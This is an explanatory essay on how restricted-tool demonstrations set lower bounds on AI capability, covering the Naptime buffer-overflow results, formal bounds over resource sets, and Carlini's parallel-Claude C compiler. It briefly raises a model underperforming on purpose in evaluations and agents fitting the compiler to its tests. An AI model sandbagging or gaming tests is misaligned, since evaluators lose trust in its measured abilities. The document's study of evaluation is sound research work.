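# Lower bounds on AI capabilities from demonstrations with restricted tools

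## Models, tools and why a success proves more than a failure

A restricted demonstration is a test in which the testers deliberately give an AI model fewer tools, less help, or a smaller budget than they could. If the model completes the task anyway, the result sets a lower bound on its capability, meaning that the model is at least that capable. Many of the best-documented cases come from software engineering and computer security, where a machine can check whether a program runs or an attack worked. The usefulness of such a bound depends on which part of the setup produced the success, so it helps to distinguish the parts of an AI system first.

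The model is the trained network alone, which takes in text and produces text. If it is asked to book the cheapest flight from London to Lisbon next Friday, it can write a convincing message that the flight is booked, but it cannot make the booking without tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same example to separate an agent's closing message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tester who counts reservations uses a different success criterion from one who counts messages claiming success, so the two will report different abilities.

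To book anything, the model needs tools, which are things outside the network that it can use during the task, such as a browser, a command line or a search engine. It also needs a scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model might reply with an instruction to open an airline's page. The scaffold then opens the page, adds its text to the running record and sends the record back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

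The system includes the model, the scaffold, the tools and any human help. If the airline's site shows a picture puzzle meant to keep bots out, and a tester solves it by hand, then a system with a person in it booked the flight. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) defends stepping in when the obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test, and notes that this is practical in a small test but not across hundreds of tasks. Even when the help is justified, it belongs in the description of what succeeded.

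The field uses these words loosely, as Hugging Face complains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts access to a calculator app as scaffolding. It is more useful to call the calculator a tool and keep "scaffold" for the program that gives the model access to it. The same glossary defines capabilities as the tasks an AI can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a capability claim that omits them is hard to test and easy to misquote.

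Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a trained model, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, budget or further training. Suppose a tester types "book me a flight" and gets a reservation in 2 trials out of 20, because the model mostly replies with travel advice. Without changing the model, a colleague rewrites the prompt to explain that the browser works and that the purchase must go through, and gets 15 out of 20. The elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and what better elicitation would obtain from the same model. For the first tester, the gap is at least 13 trials in 20, and it could be larger because a third person might do better still.

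### Success and failure as evidence

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators learn much more when a system completes a task than when it fails. They reason that completing the task shows the system can do at least that much, but after a failure, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they drew out the best the model could do. Demonstrations with restricted tools rely on this asymmetry.

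One successful booking shows that a model can book a flight. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every prompt, tool, scaffold and budget that anyone might try, including ones nobody has built yet. Fifty failures are not enough, since the browser tool may have garbled the airline's page all fifty times, or the scaffold may have cut off the instructions.

Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed. Anthropic reports that the grader failed its model Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ²-bench, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic also advises that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

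*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a "commonplace" that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and adds that a claim of inability is only as good as the effort made to get the system to perform the task. Barnett and Thiergart write that success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but this is safe to say only of the task the system completed, under the conditions of the test. They also warn that ability in one context may not carry over to another, and that test tasks may be poor stand-ins for real ones. For example, a system that booked one flight has not shown that it can book flights reliably, or that it could rebook a stranded family of five.

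### GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime

The main illustration is old but unusually clear. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests concerned buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with a single input that exploited the flaw. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program, or try again after seeing the result. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

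Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test unrealistically hard, since human researchers find flaws by forming a guess, trying it and correcting it. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the models room to reason and up to 16 steps per attempt. Its tools let a model look through the code, run small scripts and watch the program as it ran, and the scaffold checked proposed solutions automatically. They first reran Meta's original prompt, then ran the same models in Naptime. The average scores on the buffer overflow tests were these:

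| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Barnett and Thiergart summarise this as GPT-4 Turbo exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities at first, then 71% with Naptime on a single attempt and 100% on several. These figures are actually average scores that include partial credit. The correction strengthens their point, because every solution that Glazunov and Brand obtained with the original prompt was partial. A careful reader in early 2024 could have written on that evidence that GPT-4 Turbo never fully exploits a buffer overflow in these tests, but within months the same network had a perfect score with Naptime.

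Extra attempts do not explain the jump, since twenty tries with the original prompt brought GPT-4 Turbo only to 0.20. It is hard to say which change mattered most, because Naptime changed the reasoning, the tools and the number of steps together. Glazunov and Brand did test one change separately. The original prompt, which they had left as it was, never mentioned that the model had to find and exploit a vulnerability. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.72 over twenty attempts, a gain of nearly half the scale.

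The scaffold doesn't explain all of the improvement either. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same tools and gained almost nothing, which Glazunov and Brand attributed partly to the missing sentence and partly to smaller models' difficulty with chaining several tool calls. Naptime brought out a capability that GPT-4 Turbo had and GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to lack, though a failure can't prove that the capability was absent.

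In a second group of tests, on more complicated memory errors, some of the generated programs contained an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash without finding the planted flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The crashes were real, but some of these successes were evidence of a lesser skill than the one the testers had set out to measure.

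Models soon surpassed the level of skill in question. In November 2024, Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reported that Naptime's successor, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found a previously unknown flaw in the widely used database SQLite. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. The caution about measurement still applies. OpenAI tried a variety of prompts and scaffolds on GPT-6 Astra but calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because other scaffolds or longer runs might bring out more.

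*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether reasoning was switched on. Readers may mistake a failure reported this way for a limit of the technology. The audit did not rerun the tests, so it does not show how many of the failures would become successes under other conditions.

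Failures still provide some evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) measures elicitation against the effort that a motivated bad actor would plausibly make. If evaluators have clearly worked harder than that and still failed, they have some reason to think the bad actor would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, but doubt that evaluations at the time met the standard. The DeepMind paper concedes that some further improvement is always possible and does not specify how much effort is enough. A model may also underperform deliberately, which weakens its failures as evidence but not its genuine successes.

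### Why anyone would restrict tools on purpose

The purpose of a restricted demonstration is to produce a success that is hard to explain away. It is a poor way to find the most a model can do, because weak elicitation can hide ability and restricting the tools weakens elicitation further.

If the scaffold in the flight example includes a booking tool that searches every airline, compares fares and pays, a reservation shows that the model can call one function with the right date. The programmer who wrote the tool did the rest. If the model instead has an ordinary browser, a reservation shows that it found the fares, compared them and got through the payment form. The booking tool can't explain that success, though the model still had help from the browser and the scaffold.

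This argument is strong only if the missing tool would have helped, and sometimes it would not have. On the harder Naptime tests, with the shortcut removed, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.27 on a single attempt without the tools and 0.22 with them. Removing a tool can make a task less confusing for a model. A designer should check that a restriction lowers a model's performance before claiming that the model succeeded despite a handicap.

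Restricting tools can also make a test more like the situation of a person with few resources. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish amateurs from state agencies with money and specialists. A policymaker can learn about amateurs from a success that took a command line and a modest budget, whereas one that took a team of engineers and a custom toolkit is mainly evidence about state agencies. The resemblance is imperfect because amateurs can download good scaffolds for free, so a very bare setup may understate what even they could get from the model.

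Evaluators also use plain, common scaffolds to save money and to compare models on equal terms. *Open-World Evaluations* lists the cost of eliciting the best performance as one reason benchmarks underestimate capabilities. A common scaffold is cheaper, and it doesn't change between tests. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model through identical code and avoids commercial products such as Claude Code, on the grounds that a score obtained with one partly reflects the product's engineering and can't be reproduced once the product updates. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) uses a common baseline, Terminus 2, which offers little more than a command line and access to files. It also uses the developer's own scaffold where one is available.

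The plain scaffold, Terminus 2, works well for ranking models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated the strength of 25 models from their results in other scaffolds, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' results in Terminus 2. But the plain scaffold can still understate how well a model can perform. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that one model scored 64.7% in Terminus 2 and 78.4% in another scaffold on the same tasks. *Scientist World* (2026) instead runs models at the highest reasoning settings and, where it can, in their developers' official scaffolds. It accepts that it is therefore comparing pairs of model and scaffold, never models alone.

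The simpler the setup, the fewer alternative explanations there are for a success, and the further the result may fall below what the model could do without restrictions. If a model books a flight to Lisbon using only a command line, some people will report that "the AI can book flights", while others will object that the success depended heavily on the scaffold or that a single booking was luck. What minimum capability does a success under restriction establish, and for what?

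## Stating exactly what a success shows

"The AI can book flights" is too vague to check. A checkable claim would be that model M, given a command line with internet access, 200,000 tokens, one attempt and no human help, reserved the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on a named date, and that the reservation appeared in the airline's database. A skeptic can rerun the test, and can also see what the claim leaves open, such as whether M would succeed with half the tokens.

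Every claim of this kind must specify the model M, the task x, the success criterion and the resource set R. The resource set is everything the tester gave the model, including tools, tokens, attempts, hints and human help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, compiled a similar list from existing practice. For the model, they include the name, version and any fine-tuning (further training for some purpose). For the conditions, they include the settings, any add-on tools, the budget, and whether the tester used a raw interface or a chat product. They also separate the criterion for a good result from the metric, the number that summarises the results. Barnett and Thiergart's summary of the Naptime results did not clearly distinguish the two.

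In Naptime's best result, GPT-4 Turbo got full marks from the automatic checker on the set of buffer overflow tests, using Naptime's tools and 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. If a report of this result leaves out the tools and attempts, a reader could take it to cover Meta's original prompt, with which the same model never got full marks.

### From one success to a lower bound

An elicitation strategy, e, is a complete recipe for running the model. It fixes the prompt, the scaffold, which tools the model sees and how the tokens get spent. Let p(M, e, x) be the chance that M succeeds at x when the tester uses strategy e, with the success criterion held fixed. The same resources allow many strategies, some of them bad, so it helps to have a separate symbol for the best of them:

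C(M, R, x) = the highest value of p(M, e, x) over all strategies e that R allows

A demonstration tries one of the candidate strategies. That strategy's chance of success cannot exceed the highest chance among the candidates, so p(M, e, x) ≤ C(M, R, x), and p is a lower bound on C. In the earlier flight example, two testers got 2 and 15 reservations out of 20 from the same model. If they had the same resources, both results bound the same C from below, and the better prompt gives the more useful bound, about 0.75. This figure is approximate because twenty trials estimate p with some error.

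R has to include the number of attempts because it can greatly change the answer. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). How useful this is depends on whether someone can recognise a successful attempt and on the consequences of the failed ones, which are minor for exploits tried in a sandbox but could be expensive for flight bookings.

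### Adding tools

Suppose R contains a command line, and R′ contains the same command line plus a browser. A tester with R′ can still run any strategy that worked with R, simply by not offering the browser. The list of available strategies has grown and none has dropped off it, so the best strategy on the list cannot have got worse:

if R is contained in R′, then C(M, R, x) ≤ C(M, R′, x)

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues put nearly the same rule in words. They call the resources and opportunities around a system its "affordances", and write that more affordances give it greater capabilities in its current setting. "At least as great" would be more accurate, since a currency converter doesn't help a system fix a spelling mistake.

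The rule concerns the best strategy. The score of a particular agent can easily fall when its tools increase. Here are some invented chances of success for the flight task:

| Strategy | Chance of success | With command line only | With command line and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the command line only | 0.60 | available | available |
| Offer both tools, let the model choose | 0.45 | unavailable | available |
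| Compare fares in the browser, then book from the command line | 0.75 | unavailable | available |

An agent whose scaffold always offers the model every installed tool succeeds 60% of the time with the command line alone. After someone installs the browser, the model picks it half the time and gets through the airline's page on only 30% of those occasions. The agent's score drops to 0.45, but C rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Even if the combined strategy and every other use of the browser had done worse than 0.60, C would have stayed at 0.60, because the tester could still hide the browser.

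That last step assumes that a strategy can leave the new tools unused. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) show that models can answer easy questions wrongly when offered a tool, even if they don't call it. They asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, first with no tools and then with a related tool that could not answer the question, like one for looking up astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools it correctly identified an anemometer, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

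The rule therefore holds only if the tester can hide the unused tool from the model. It is not enough that the model never calls it. In this experiment, the tester could restore the old scores by taking the tool off the list, so C did not fall. Adding one sentence of instruction also raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. But if a commercial product always lists its tools to the model, no strategy can hide them, and the product's resources do not really contain the plain model's. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and two of them, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a current model would do.

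Using a tool can also reduce accuracy by more than the tool improves it. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic problems padded with distracting text. The small model Qwen3-4B got 85.4% right by reasoning in plain text and 52.1% right as an agent with a calculator. They then added the parts of the agent one at a time. The format for calling tools, without a tool, lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Running the full calling procedure with a dummy calculator lowered it by another 54.2, and making the calculator work raised it by 21.4. The dummy's useless replies may have misled the model, so the procedure alone probably accounts for less than 54.2 points. On questions that required looking up facts, the models they tested lost at most 2.5 points overall. Someone who has a calculator can still reason in plain text, so none of these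 losses lowers C.

The rule also assumes that the task and the budget stay the same. Adding tools can shrink the budget, because their descriptions take up tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request, and some setups used more than 134,000. If a scaffold must load 134,000 tokens of tool descriptions into a budget of 200,000, the model has only 66,000 left for the work, and the rule no longer applies. Adding human help can also break the rule if the helper has to approve every step and sometimes says no.

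### Removing and swapping tools

Under the assumptions above, a success with a few tools therefore gives a lower bound on capability for every setup that has at least those tools. This is the main advantage of a restricted demonstration. For example, if an AI system makes a booking using only a command line, it could also make that booking with a command line, a browser and a travel agent's database.

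A lower bound shown with one set of tools does not carry over to a smaller set. If M succeeds with a command line and a browser, C with the command line alone could be anything from zero up to its value with both. If someone showed that no strategy with both tools succeeds more than 10% of the time, that upper bound would also hold for either tool alone. Showing this is very hard, for the same reasons that failures are generally weak evidence.

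If the log of a successful run shows that the model never opened the browser, there is good reason to expect it to succeed without one. But the model still knew it had a browser, and the experiment by Paturi and colleagues shows that this knowledge alone can change what a model does. In their data the change was usually for the worse, so removing the browser might even help. The tester should rerun the task without the browser before claiming the stronger bound, that the model can succeed without it.

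Swapping one tool for another is harder to reason about. Suppose the model originally succeeded with a browser, and the new setup has a command line with internet access instead. A short script can fetch a web page and reduce it to text, which may be all the model used the browser for. If the script does everything the successful strategy needed, and running it uses 5,000 extra tokens, then a bound obtained with a browser and 200,000 tokens carries over to the command line with 205,000 tokens, but not necessarily with 200,000.

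If the tester writes the script, it should be listed in the new resource set. If the model has to write the script, it might fail. If it produces a working script 80% of the time and then books the flight 60% of the time, as it did with the browser, the bound for the new setup is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The bound should be lower if writing the script leaves the model less room to think about the booking.

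Coding agents are the best evidence that a general tool can replace many special ones. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 separate tools, while Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. This makes it plausible that a model with a command line can search, read and edit files without a dedicated tool for each. But the results come from different models at different times, so they don't measure how much worse a model does without the other 42 or so tools. A command line with no network connection also can't supply the contents of an airline's database or a hint from a human expert.

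Since models can build or fetch tools, R may be larger than it looks. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do with its current resources from what it can do with resources it could go on to obtain. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could use a browser to find a calculator. The definition of C already covers such cases, because fetching a calculator is one of the strategies that the browser allows. Banning the browser but leaving the command line connected to the internet restricts very little, because the model could download a browser.

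### What counts as being able to do something

Suppose C is 0.001. Is the model capable of the task?

Philosophers have used darts to debate whether success shows ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes Susie, a haphazard player who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. When she does hit it, it seems odd to deny that she was able to, but also odd to credit her with an ability she has no control over. Mandelkern defends the view that success entails ability, but only for a particular throw at a particular time, and says everyone will agree that one hit doesn't show she can hit bullseyes in general. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, grants that a player who has hit the bullseye was able to hit it on that throw, but denies the general principle that success entails ability. If the board is divided into a million tiny regions, a poor player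 who never misses the board is certain to hit one of them. The principle would then imply that there is some tiny region the player is able to hit on this throw, which would be an incredible claim for a poor player to make.

Machine learning researchers often use the permissive reading. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, count a problem as within a model's scope if any of k sampled answers is correct, with k as high as 1,024. The share of problems solved in this sense is called pass@k. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that here rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better on one try, but the original models solved more problems when given many tries, leading by about nine percentage points at 128 tries on one mathematics benchmark. The training therefore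 made the models less capable if any success counts, but more capable if success has to come on the first try. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) still treats performance over a large number of tries as the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that enough tries will solve any problem on which the chance of success is above zero. One set of probability problems they used had only 30 possible answers, and the untrained model solved them all when given 8,192 tries per problem. Someone guessing at random among 30 answers has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k, the number of tries, to 32 to avoid rewarding repeated guessing, but a random guesser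 would still have a 66% chance in 32 tries.

Dragoi and colleagues choose a reliability threshold, τ, instead of a number of tries, k, and report the share of problems on which the model's chance of success per try is at least τ. They imagine model A, which has a 50% chance on every problem, and model B, which always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both average 50% on one try. With ten tries, A solves 99.9% of the problems and B still solves 50%. With τ set at 80%, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, so which model is "more capable" depends on the measure.

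Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems in one benchmark and 5 out of 6 in another. They also tested the models on programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. This answers the objection well for their own results, but it doesn't help someone who reports only that one answer in a thousand was right on a test with thirty options.

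The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, whose 2024 work Carro and colleagues draw on, propose a stricter reading. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions (prompts, settings, tools), it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They don't assume that models have intentions. Their example is an imaginary program that picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, so under the permissive reading it can do almost anything, but Harding and Sharadin hold that it has hardly any abilities.

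They suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, the tester can change 23 to 24, and the answer should change. The tester can also reword the question without changing the numbers, and the answer should stay the same. A model that had been told to reply 57 to everything would fail the first check. They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, and it is often unclear how much rewording would expose a memorised answer.

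If any success counts, one is enough, but the tester has to report every attempt, including the failures, and show that guessing would be unlikely to get the same result. Harding and Sharadin's reading instead requires many versions of the task, a rule set in advance for which runs count as tries, and a high rate of success among the tries. The tester must also report how many runs the rule excluded. In the example of 2 bookings in 20 runs, suppose the model gave travel advice 17 times and tried to book 3 times. Its success rate is 10% over all runs and 67% over the tries. Three tries is very few, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claims based on a narrow range of tries.

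Their reading has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that no prompt gets it to try. It might still be true that such a model would succeed if it tried, yet the model seems to have lost the ability. Their repair requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. C handles the case more directly. It is zero if R allows only prompts, but could be high if R also allows further training, which might undo the refusals.

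It is usually better to report the chance of success and the number of attempts than to argue about the word. If the concern is an attacker who can try a thousand times for free, R should include a thousand attempts. Someone who wants to rely on the model for their own travel should allow one attempt and require C to be close to 1. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability varies, and that a single success may be cause for concern for some harmful abilities.

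A model that has memorised the solution to a test will succeed every time, so C for that exact test is 1 even if the model would fail similar tests. The remedy is to define x as a family of tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight on routes and dates that the tester draws at random, so that memorising one of them is little help with the rest.

### Does the bound belong to the model or the system?

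The chance p(M, e, x) describes a system because it depends on one particular way of running the model, whereas C(M, R, x) does not depend on any one scaffold and describes the model relative to a resource set. A demonstration measures p(M, e, x) and gives a lower bound on C(M, R, x). For example, "GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime averaged 1.00 over 20 attempts" is a claim about a system, and "With tools like Naptime's, someone can get GPT-4 Turbo to solve these tests" is a claim about the model and a resource set. "GPT-4 Turbo can exploit buffer overflows" leaves out the resource set and is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

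Researchers set the boundary of the model differently, mostly because they have different purposes. Sharkey and colleagues, who are interested in audits, prefer to judge whole systems. They point out that a model that can't attack computers might become able to if its prompt included the manual for attack software. Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Harding and Sharadin set the narrowest boundary, counting only the mathematical function that scores possible next tokens as the model. They treat even the procedure for choosing among those tokens as a background condition. They regard this boundary as a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.

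For restricted demonstrations, it is most useful to draw the line narrowly, around the network alone, because their purpose is to vary what surrounds it. A tester who uses a commercial product may be unable to do this, because the developer may have added instructions, filters or tools that the tester cannot see. The tester should then name the product and its version in the claim, and note in R that some of the setup is unknown.

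Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned network as a new model. But further training can also be a form of elicitation, so a claim that relies on it should list in R the amount of training and the data used. If a few hours of training on a handful of examples produces a success, that is some evidence that the original network nearly had the ability already. If it takes months and a large new dataset, the success is much stronger evidence about the new network's abilities than about the original's.

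A tester can also put a much weaker model into the scaffold to see how much of the success almost any model would have achieved with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo provided this comparison for Naptime, and it scored poorly. If it had also scored 1.00, GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 would have been mainly evidence about the scaffold and its tools. The comparison can't show what percentage of the credit belongs to the model and what percentage to the tools, because the success depended on having both the tools and a model that could use them.

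The distinction matters in practice when a developer puts a filter around a model. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful output of some kind. The network inside the filtered system can still produce such output. A lower bound for the bare network doesn't apply to the product, because the product's users have no way to switch the filter off. It does apply to anyone who steals the network and runs it without the filter, if they have the resources listed in R.

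## Choosing what to withhold

When listing the resource set R, a tester must also decide what to withhold. Every success has rival explanations, in which the system got the result without the ability the tester wants to demonstrate. Each restriction rules out only some of these explanations.

| Restriction | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No tools and a single call | A tool did the work, or error messages led the model to the answer | The model remembered the answer or guessed it |
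| A command line only | A purpose-built tool contained the hard part | A program or file already on the machine contained it |
| No internet | The model looked up the solution or downloaded a program that solves the task | The model remembered the solution or found it in local files |
| Public tools only | A private toolkit did work that outsiders can't reproduce | A public tool did most of the work |
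| A small budget | The system tried everything until something worked | The model remembered the answer, or an early try was lucky |
| No human help | A person steered the model past the hard steps | A person did the hard part beforehand, in the prompt, the tests or the scaffold |
| A fixed assistant for part of the work | The model did well because it was good at the assistant's part | The assistant repaired the model's mistakes |

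The strictest option is to allow the model a single call and no tools. *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…* shows how much one tool can contribute. Models of many sizes attempted 699 programming tasks in C. Giving them a compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, raised the share of their programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Small models with the compiler could beat larger ones without it. If a model writes a working program in a single call, error messages can't have helped. But the restriction also excludes most tasks worth testing, such as booking a flight, because they can't be done in one reply.

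A model restricted to a command line can still run every program and read every file on the machine. If an open-source fare finder is installed, the tester has unintentionally supplied a booking tool. Cutting the internet connection is safer than only telling the model in the prompt not to use it, because then nobody has to check whether the model obeys.

Limiting a model to public tools mainly makes the result easier to repeat, since anyone with the same model can download the same programs. However, some free programs do nearly the whole job by themselves. A small token budget rules out exhaustive search, but it can favour a model that has seen the answer over one that has to work it out, because reciting a known solution takes few tokens.

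### A C compiler built offline

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one of the largest demonstrations of this kind in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, to write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. The goal was a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

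Each agent worked in its own sealed-off environment on a copy of the shared code. It claimed a job by writing a small text file, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. Whenever a session ended, the scaffold started another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

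Carlini withheld the internet, any Rust library beyond the standard one, and live conversation with a person. No agent was in charge of the others. He supplied a good deal:

- a prompt with the requirements and a few design decisions
- high-quality test suites, and scripts for building well-known open-source programs
- the loop, the shared repository and the system for claiming jobs
- special roles for some agents, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design
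- automatic checks that stopped new work from breaking old work, added after the agents began doing this often
- GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, as a reference to compare against

GCC became essential when the agents reached the kernel. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was one giant task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler weren't the source of the problem. If it broke, the test program could switch more of those files back to GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. The agents could then work on different bugs at once.

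"No human help" is therefore true of the sessions but not of the project. According to the project's public page, Anthropic's *CCC*, a person wrote tests for the model to pass but never debugged the code with it. Carlini writes that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that he watched for mistakes and designed new tests in response. A critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and inventing workarounds when the agents got stuck. Waldek Hebisch (2026) wrote on the newsgroup comp.compilers that the prompts presumably drew on Carlini's experience of the same project with earlier Claude models. These are fair objections to the word "autonomous". The result still stands, but R must include a skilled engineer's continuing attention.

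### What was wrong with the compiler

Carlini reported many of the defects himself. PCs with x86 processors need some 16-bit code to start Linux, and it must fit within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so the compiler passed this part to GCC. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a finished file. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

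Outside testers found more problems with the compiler. Derek Jones, who has long experience of writing commercial compilers, reported in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) that it accepted many programs it should have rejected, such as ones that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. It also contained code for a standard optimisation that it never performed in his tests. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested the released version on Linux 6.9 and the database SQLite. According to a summary of the results, it compiled all the kernel's C files, but linking failed because of faulty entries in the files it had produced. SQLite gave correct results but ran 737 to 158,000 times slower than when compiled with GCC.

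Some of this disagreement with Carlini's report may come from testing different versions of the code, since the agents kept changing it after he published. The project's page later listed a built-in assembler and linker as the default, with GCC as an option. A claim that "the compiler builds Linux" needs a version number and a statement of which parts GCC supplied.

A more serious worry is that the agents fitted the compiler to its tests. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the toolkit behind many modern compilers, took this view in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) after reading the code. He called the result a "competent textbook implementation", about what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and thought that remarkable. But several design choices looked to him like ways of passing tests, and he expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond them.

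Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, checked something close to this. In an earlier test, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one of the group's generators and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr collected failing programs, cut each down to a few lines and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex use them to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each generator exposed no further mistranslation. He concluded that the compiler had not been hopelessly specialised to its original tests, though it easily could have been.

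The two findings concern different compilers. The compiler that Opus 4.6 delivered mistranslated a noticeable share of the random programs, although Anthropic lists many real programs, including PostgreSQL, that passed their own test suites when compiled with it. The repaired compiler was nearly correct on the part of C that the generators cover, but Codex and Regehr had contributed to it, so it can't raise the bound for Opus 4.6. It does suggest that the original was closer to correct than its failure rate implied.

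### Was it a clean room?

Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. Software companies usually use the phrase more strictly, to mean that the people writing a program have never seen the code of the one they are imitating. Opus 4.6 had learned from a lot of public source code. Lattner considers it clear that GCC and LLVM were in the training data, and writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust".

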